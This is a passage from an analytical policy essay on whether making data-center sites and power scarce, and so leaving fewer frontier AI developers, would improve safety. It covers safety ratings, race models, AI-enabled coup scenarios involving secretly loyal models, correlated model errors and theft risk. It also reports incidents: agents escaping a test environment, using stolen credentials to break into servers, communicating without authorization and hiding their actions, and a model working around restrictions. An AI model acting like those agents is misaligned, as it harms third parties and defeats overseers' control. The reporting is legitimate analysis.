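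Whether they would is a separate question. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its latest ratings of AI companies in July 2026, using evidence collected up to June 3. Each company's overall score is the average of its scores in six areas, on a scale from 0 to 4.3. One area, existential safety, covers plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

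| Developer | Overall score | Overall grade | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek (China) | 0.47 | F | F | No |
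| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | No |

At first sight, the safety scores support the argument. The three companies with the most computing power at the end of 2025 have the three highest scores. The five American developers rank in the same order on safety as on computing power, except that Anthropic moves from third to first.

Wealth explains the scores less well. Google and Meta had enormous advertising profits long before Anthropic had much revenue, yet both score lower than Anthropic. Alibaba scores about the same as Z.ai, a far smaller company. SpaceXAI is the clearest counterexample because its score fell as its resources grew. By mid-2026 it had perhaps 80% more computing power than at the end of 2025, but it had dropped from fourth to seventh place in the index. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in its risk assessments.

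The top three may simply have cared about safety for longer. The reviewers placed them above the rest on existential safety only because they had longer research records and supported outside researchers, and found that none of the three had an explicit strategy. The largest developers have also had safety incidents, so a high rank in the index means only that a company did better than the others.

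The index has weaknesses that probably favor large companies. It relies mainly on public documents, which take staff to write, and it can't verify what companies report. It doesn't assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this. Four of the five lowest-rated companies did not answer the survey, so their low ratings may partly reflect poor disclosure. The panel had few ways to measure safety culture.

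Testing the models directly avoids some of these problems. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that Google's and xAI's models had weaker safeguards against misuse than Anthropic's and OpenAI's, which is further evidence that a rich parent company does not guarantee careful work. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports on another comparison, in which open-weight models did worst. Many of those models come from companies with less money, but publishing a model's parameters also lets users remove its safeguards, and more spending on safety would not easily prevent that.

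Good safety work at the frontier probably requires money, since a developer can't run large evaluations or maintain a research team without it. All five leading American developers have enough, but they differ greatly in how they choose to use it.

### Which developers friction would remove

The four arguments assume that the developers that remain are at least as careful as those that leave. But siting, power and permitting costs don't select for careful developers, because utilities, lenders and county commissioners don't ask how a developer tests its models. Utilities check a company's credit rating and cash, lenders want a permit and a reliable tenant, and commissioners hear complaints about noise, water and electricity bills.

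The highest-rated and lowest-rated American developers show how badly these criteria can match safety. Anthropic has the best score in the index but rents nearly all its computing power. SpaceXAI has the worst score of the five, but its parent company, SpaceX, is one of the companies that rent computing power to Anthropic. If power became scarcer, SpaceX could take its chips back for its own models. Anthropic would probably survive because it has other suppliers and much more revenue from AI, but the shortage would affect it first.

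When permits are slow, a company can gain time on more cautious competitors by taking risks with regulators, as xAI did when it ran its Mississippi turbines without an air permit. A company that pushes legal limits on power isn't necessarily careless with its models.

American siting rules also hardly affect four of the five lowest-rated companies in the index, because they are Chinese or French. These companies might lose access to some rented capacity in the United States, but they could keep training models elsewhere.

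Which developer leaves can matter more than how many remain. Suppose four careful developers each have a 1% chance of releasing a dangerous model by mistake and a careless one has a 20% chance. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one release is 23%, the same as for five developers at 5% each. The chance falls only to 22% if a careful developer leaves, but to 4% if the careless one does. A licensing system could target the careless developer, whereas a collateral requirement would remove it only by coincidence.

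The difficulty of getting sites, power and permits might still favor safer developers indirectly. Banks, insurers and local officials could come to see a record of AI incidents as a financial or political risk, and careless developers would then find it harder to get sites. Utilities' current credit tests and the hearings on data centers show little evidence of this.

### Slowing every developer and removing some

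A moratorium can slow every developer's growth, and it can remove some developers while the rest continue. People who argue about moratoriums often merge these effects, but a policy can have one without the other. Sastry and colleagues treat the overall pace of AI progress and the distribution of AI development as separate things that a government could try to change.

An equal delay for everyone leaves the number of developers and their relative positions unchanged, so in the race model it has no direct effect on safety. It helps only if people use the time well, for example to develop better tests, pass laws or negotiate an agreement. Suppose a delay allowed evaluators to cut each developer's chance of misjudging a dangerous model from 5% to 2.5%. With five developers and independent errors, the chance that at least one of them releases such a model would fall from 23% to 12%. Without better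 testing, friction would have to reduce the number of developers to two or three to lower the risk about as much.

Removing developers can instead speed up those that remain. Suppose five equal developers share a fixed supply of computing power, two give up, and the other three rent what they leave behind. Each of the three then has 67% more. Under the earlier formula relating computing power to how far a developer lags, with the same assumed growth rates, they would reach any given level of capability about two and a half months sooner, so someone who supported a moratorium to gain time would have lost time. But the three might also face less pressure to cut corners, so the overall effect on safety could go either way.

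The moratoriums of 2026 have so far had little of either effect. Subtracting all the capacity that SemiAnalysis expected them to delay from its forecast of new capacity for 2027 would reduce the total by only about 6%. By the same formula, a 6% reduction in every developer's computing power would cause a delay of roughly nine days.

A long national moratorium, such as the one in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, would hold back both the leading developers, which would soon outgrow their existing sites, and newcomers, which would have no sites of their own.

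A government that wanted only to slow development could limit the growth of every developer's computing power, including at existing sites, and reserve some capacity for new companies. One that wanted only to remove careless companies could license developers based on their safety practices. Both policies would require information that county boards and utilities don't collect, such as which companies use each data center and how they test their models. A joint international pause, like the one Anthropic and OpenAI say they could support, would slow all its participants without removing any, but its supporters have not defined what would trigger it or who would decide when it ends.

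## Safety arguments against fewer and larger developers

If only a few companies can train frontier models, each controls more of the most capable AI. Each company's leaders then have more power to misuse, its mistakes reach more people, and employees who object have fewer other places to work. A few close rivals would also probably not race much less than a larger number would.

### How a small group could seize power

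A coup usually needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and it fails if enough of them refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI systems more capable than people could do this work instead, allowing a very small group, or even one person, to take over an established democracy. Nobody has tried this, so the argument rests on reasoning about future systems. The paper covers three ways of taking power, and the number of developers matters much more for some than for others.

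A head of government could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person. The main protections are the law and built-in rules about which orders the systems should refuse. Extra developers may not help, because the leader needs only one willing supplier. If each developer had an independent 20% chance of agreeing, the chance of finding at least one would be 67% with five developers and 59% with four.

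The head of an AI company could train its models to be secretly loyal to him or her. The models would pass the military's security tests, then turn against the government once the military depended on them. Having several developers gives some protection. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers, so that one company's secretly loyal models do not run all of them. Rival developers also employ people with the skills to detect secret loyalties. But a coup may not need most of a country's forces. If the military divided its AI systems equally among its suppliers, a disloyal company would control 20% of them with five suppliers and 25% with four, and neither share is clearly too small for a coup.

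Executives or officials could also keep exclusive access to a system that is far better than any other at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design, and use it to build up power until they could stage a coup. This danger depends most on competition, particularly on how far behind the second-best developer is. A four-month lead, like the one the best closed models have over open-weight ones, would be a bigger advantage if AI took over AI research. If progress became ten times as fast, the leader would gain as much in four months as it now does in more than three years. The leader's access would become more exclusive if its closest competitor dropped out, but not if its weakest one did.

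The number of developers also doesn't measure how much computing power each one has. A developer can run only as many copies of a system as its chips allow. A several-year moratorium would leave most of the capacity with companies that already have sites, which would increase their power even if the number of developers stayed at five.

### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) examines the extreme case, in which a single Western project develops artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can do nearly any intellectual work at least as well as people. A single project would have advantages. Western companies would no longer compete with each other, so they would have less reason to neglect safety. Combining their computing power could give the West a longer lead over China, and the project could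 use that lead to pause at the most dangerous stage. It would also have fewer security systems to defend, more money to defend them, and closer help from the government.

Hadshar and Davidson doubt that these advantages would be large. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could reduce racing among several companies. China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the Western project's work. Bureaucracy could cancel out some of the speed gained from combining chips. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it harder to stop at the crucial moment.

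The main objection to a single Western project is that it would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitor with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would have little commercial reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have less access to them. It would also work more closely with the government, making each less independent of the other. Its founders could set rules against this, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models or banning it from political lobbying. But its leaders could later abandon those rules, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive. This is a strong point because the rules would matter most when the project was powerful enough to ignore them.

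Forethought concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good but calls the question very uncertain. People disagree partly because they differ on how likely AI systems are to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of disaster from this below 10%. Someone who thought it much higher could accept more concentrated power in return for even a small reduction in that risk. Hadshar and Davidson also think that the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement is larger than the difference between one project and several. Forethought has since examined international projects, including one that would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure, modeled on Intelsat, a satellite organization that many governments owned together.

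Some people think a single project is inevitable because training runs need ever more money and energy. Forethought replies that these costs push toward fewer projects but not necessarily toward one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and still cover their costs. The threshold is somewhat higher because competition would lower prices. In the Cournot entry model, a market has room for a second firm once a monopolist would earn 2.25 times the fixed cost, and for a fifth once it would earn nine times that cost.

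### When different models share a flaw

Having several developers protects users only if their models fail in different ways. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many organizations rely on the same model. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can seem best to each organization yet leave society worse off than independent, noisier judgments would, because all the organizations make the same mistakes.

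*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), for example, simulated hiring by 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants randomly and independently, 0.3% would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates, so shared errors explain only part of the difference.

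The number of developers matters much here only if flaws are independent. The table shows the chance that every developer's model has a serious hidden flaw, assuming each model has a 5% chance of one. In the last column, half of each model's risk comes from a cause that affects all developers.

| Developers | Independent flaws | Half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.6% |
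| 4 | 0.0006% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 2.5% |

This argument concerns harm that occurs only if all developers fail, so each additional developer reduces the risk. The unilateralist's curse is the opposite case, in which one developer's mistake is enough to cause harm and each additional developer adds risk. But if developers share many flaws, most of the benefit comes from having a second developer, and going from five to four barely changes the risk.

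Evidence suggests that language models from different developers make many of the same errors. Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. On the first set, two models from the same company agreed on errors only about two percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. Accuracy had a much larger effect, with two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreeing about 13 points more often. Because frontier models are the most accurate, these results weaken the case for relying on five developers' models to fail in different ways.

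Part of this agreement may come from the difficulty of the questions. Suppose two models each get 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, and half of the questions are hard. Each model is wrong 30% of the time. Even if the models have nothing in common, both will be wrong on 13% of questions, rather than the 9% found by multiplying their overall error rates, because both make more mistakes on the hard questions. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, accounted for question difficulty and found that much of the excess agreement disappeared or even reversed. They warn that this adjustment can hide real similarity. When they tested it on a group of nearly identical prediction programs, it attributed the programs' shared mistakes to question difficulty, and the programs no longer looked alike.

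For safety, how often models fail together matters more than why. If every developer's model misses the same danger because it is hard to spot, users are no better protected than if the developers had copied each other's mistakes. The cause still affects the remedy, since adding a different developer can help with copied mistakes but not with a problem that is too hard for all of them.

Experiments with computer programs measure how much protection a second or third model gives. In 1986 Knight and Leveson asked 27 programmers to write the same missile-defense program and found that the programs often failed on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using models from several companies. They ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million test cases, and two or more programs failed on 429 of them,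 compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent. Taking the majority answer of three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of all possible groups of three had no failures.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 12 models and 224 programming problems to compare groups of programs written by one model with groups written by several. With several models, a vote among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that fully independent programs would have given. With one model, the share was below 30%.

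Majority voting can reduce accuracy if one model is much better than the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

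Two studies comparing the errors of leading companies' models reached different results. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. That measure overstates how alike the models are, because a surprising event makes all reasonable forecasters wrong in the same direction. But surprising events probably do not explain all of the correlation, since Spiro cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best models on its 62 tasks, and correlations of around 0.9 among a group of weaker models. The test is small, but it shows that highly accurate models do not always make the same errors.

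In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) conclude that the number of companies is a poor predictor of whether models will fail together. They measured how differently 38 models construct their answers and used the results to choose groups of five. By majority vote, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability. A government that wanted backup systems could therefore benefit somewhat from testing models for differences, as well as from buying from several companies.

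All of these studies measure wrong answers or faulty code. None tests whether models from different companies would disobey instructions at the same time, which would be a far more dangerous shared failure. Copies of one company's model have disobeyed together. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information for a task. Tieman and Markou write that hundreds of agents took part and that few refused.

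### Employees who object and outsiders who check

The break-in led to a dispute about who may examine a developer's conduct. OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Around October 1, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

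OpenAI says it found a pattern of misconduct by all three fired employees, including several violations of its rules on sensitive information, but it has not disclosed the specific violations. It said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and it did not link them to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It also denies abandoning its safety commitments, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

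The researchers give a different account in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), and in social media posts. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing the relevant policies during the investigation. Wang says OpenAI objected to her access to an executive's email, which it had given her for recruiting and which she had asked its IT staff to remove. She says she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable to people. He says he had senior support, removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and lost his job for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. All three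 deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to The Information.

Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI and the researchers both have reputations to protect, and the evidence that could settle the matter is inside the company. The letter's wider concern is that remaining employees will be afraid to speak and that OpenAI will use the dismissals to limit METR's access. Either would weaken outside checks, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

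Such a dispute would be more serious with fewer developers. A researcher who loses a job at one of five leading American developers can apply to four others, but if there were only two, just one other would remain. Safety researchers can also work outside these companies. Before joining OpenAI, Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute and Balesni helped found Apollo Research, which studies misbehavior in AI models. But outside evaluators depend on developers for access to unreleased models and internal records. If METR could study only two companies' models and one denied it access, it would lose half of its subjects.

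Large companies may also have more internal dissent. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier*. A company can fire three people more easily than 394, especially if competitors are eager to hire them. Dissenters' protection therefore depends partly on having competitors, although four would probably protect them nearly as well as five.

Rival safety teams provide another check. Forethought points out that competitors have a reason to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look more responsible. Regulators can also compare developers with each other. If one developer says a certain test is impossible and a competitor already runs it, the regulator knows the claim is false. A regulator overseeing only one developer would have to rely much more on what that developer told it.

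Supporters of having fewer developers reply that a regulator could watch each one more closely. A government could watch a larger number just as closely by hiring more inspectors, but if only a few developers were left, it would find it harder to regain the ability to do without any one of them. If the military and most hospitals relied on the same developer, officials would hesitate to suspend its models even after a serious incident.

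Incidents in 2026 show that a developer's size does not guarantee safe conduct. NPR reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into companies over the summer, communicated with each other without authorization and tried to hide what they had done. In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The two companies have the highest scores in the Future of Life Institute's safety index and some of the largest budgets in the industry.

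The incidents do not show that smaller developers are safer. A company that runs more agents has more opportunities for something to go wrong, and large companies' investigations find cases that a smaller company might never notice or report. A fair comparison would need the number of incidents relative to agent activity, from developers that all follow the same disclosure rules.

An industry with fewer companies may also have more political influence. Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a safety law would cost the industry $1 billion, and a $100 million campaign could defeat it. With 20 equal companies, each would save only $50 million, so none would pay for the campaign alone and each would hope that others did. With five, each would save $200 million, so any one would gain by paying for the whole campaign. Going from five to four raises each company's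 saving to $250 million, but a company would already gain by paying alone when there were five.

Large companies do not always win political fights. Amazon, Google and Microsoft failed to stop AEP Ohio's tariff, which had well-organized supporters. But large companies may face fewer well-organized opponents on AI safety laws, because most people who would benefit from a safer model have little money at stake in any single law.

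### Whether a few rivals race less

Most versions of the race model predict more risk when more teams compete. Economists have studied the related question of whether companies work faster when they have more rivals for a single prize, such as a patent. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, found that each company invests less when it has more rivals, because it is less likely to win. Lee and Wilde (1980) changed the model so that companies pay for research continuously until someone succeeds, and found that each company invests more when it has more rivals. Frontier developers are closer to the companies in Lee and Wilde's model, since they keep buying computing power throughout the race.

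A simple version shows how the effect changes with the number of developers. Let each developer choose a speed x, which is also its yearly rate of success. Speed x costs x²/2 a year, and the first developer to succeed wins a prize worth 1. If developers discount future payoffs by 10% a year and there are n of them, each one's best speed satisfies

(1 − x)(0.1 + nx) = x − x²/2.

| Developers | Speed of each |
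|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.95 |

Speed nearly doubles when a single developer gets one competitor, but falls by only about 3% when five developers become four. The exact speeds depend on the assumed costs and prize, but in this model two or three developers would still race hard, while a single project would race much less.

Closely matched developers may race harder than unevenly matched ones. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) found that innovation, measured by British companies' patents, rose with competition up to a point and then fell. The paper attributes the rise to companies with similar technology, which innovate to escape competition from each other. Companies far behind have less reason to innovate when competition is intense. If siting, power and permitting costs removed the weakest developers,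 the rest might be more evenly matched and so feel more pressure to innovate. The study measured innovation, not safety precautions, so it supports a prediction about speed more than one about safety.

A small group does have an advantage in making agreements. Suppose n companies split a profit equally every year as long as all of them keep an agreement. A company that breaks it takes the whole profit for one year, and then the agreement collapses and nobody earns anything. Keeping the agreement is worthwhile for a company that values profit next year at least 1 − 1/n times as much as the same profit this year. That threshold is 50% for two companies, 75% for four and 80% for five. Balesni's work on keeping models' reasoning readable was an attempt at such an agreement, and would presumably have been harder with 20 developers. But agreements are fragile if breaking one could give a company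 a permanent lead, because the threat of losing future profits would no longer deter it.

Counting developers overstates the number that can act freely when some rent computing power from a competitor. SpaceX, for example, will soon be able to take back, at short notice, the chips it rents to Anthropic. A supplier in that position could use the threat to influence its customer's prices, release dates or public criticism. There is no sign that SpaceX has done this, and the rent gives it a strong reason not to. But two developers in this relationship are still less independent than two that own their data centers. Scarce sites would increase the supplier's power, because the customer would have more trouble finding another supplier.

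A landlord could also use this power to improve safety by cutting off a reckless tenant. But it would then be a private regulator with a commercial interest in the result and no duty to explain its decision.

### How many places a thief could try

A stolen model could give criminals or a hostile government dangerous abilities without the cost of training it. More developers give thieves more targets. If each developer had an independent 3% chance of losing its best model in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 14.1% with five developers and 11.5% with four.

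Hadshar and Davidson think this advantage could disappear because a larger project would attract more serious attacks, and might attract them earlier, before its defenses were ready. In the example, four developers would be no safer than five if each one's risk rose from 3% to about 3.7%. A single project would be safer than five only if its risk stayed below 14.1%. It would probably have better security than any one company, but it would also be the obvious target for China and other capable attackers. Hadshar and Davidson expect it to do more to keep models from criminals than from China. They argue that a government could instead provide strong security to several companies or require them to have it.

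The number of developers is an incomplete measure of the number of targets for thieves, because a developer has to place its model's parameters in the data centers that serve its customers. Anthropic, for example, rents data center capacity from several competing companies. Hadshar and Davidson note that some weaknesses grow with the total number of buildings and employees, so a very large project could have more weaknesses of this kind than several small projects combined. If power shortages led developers to divide their work among many smaller sites, thieves could have more places to attack even if there were fewer developers.
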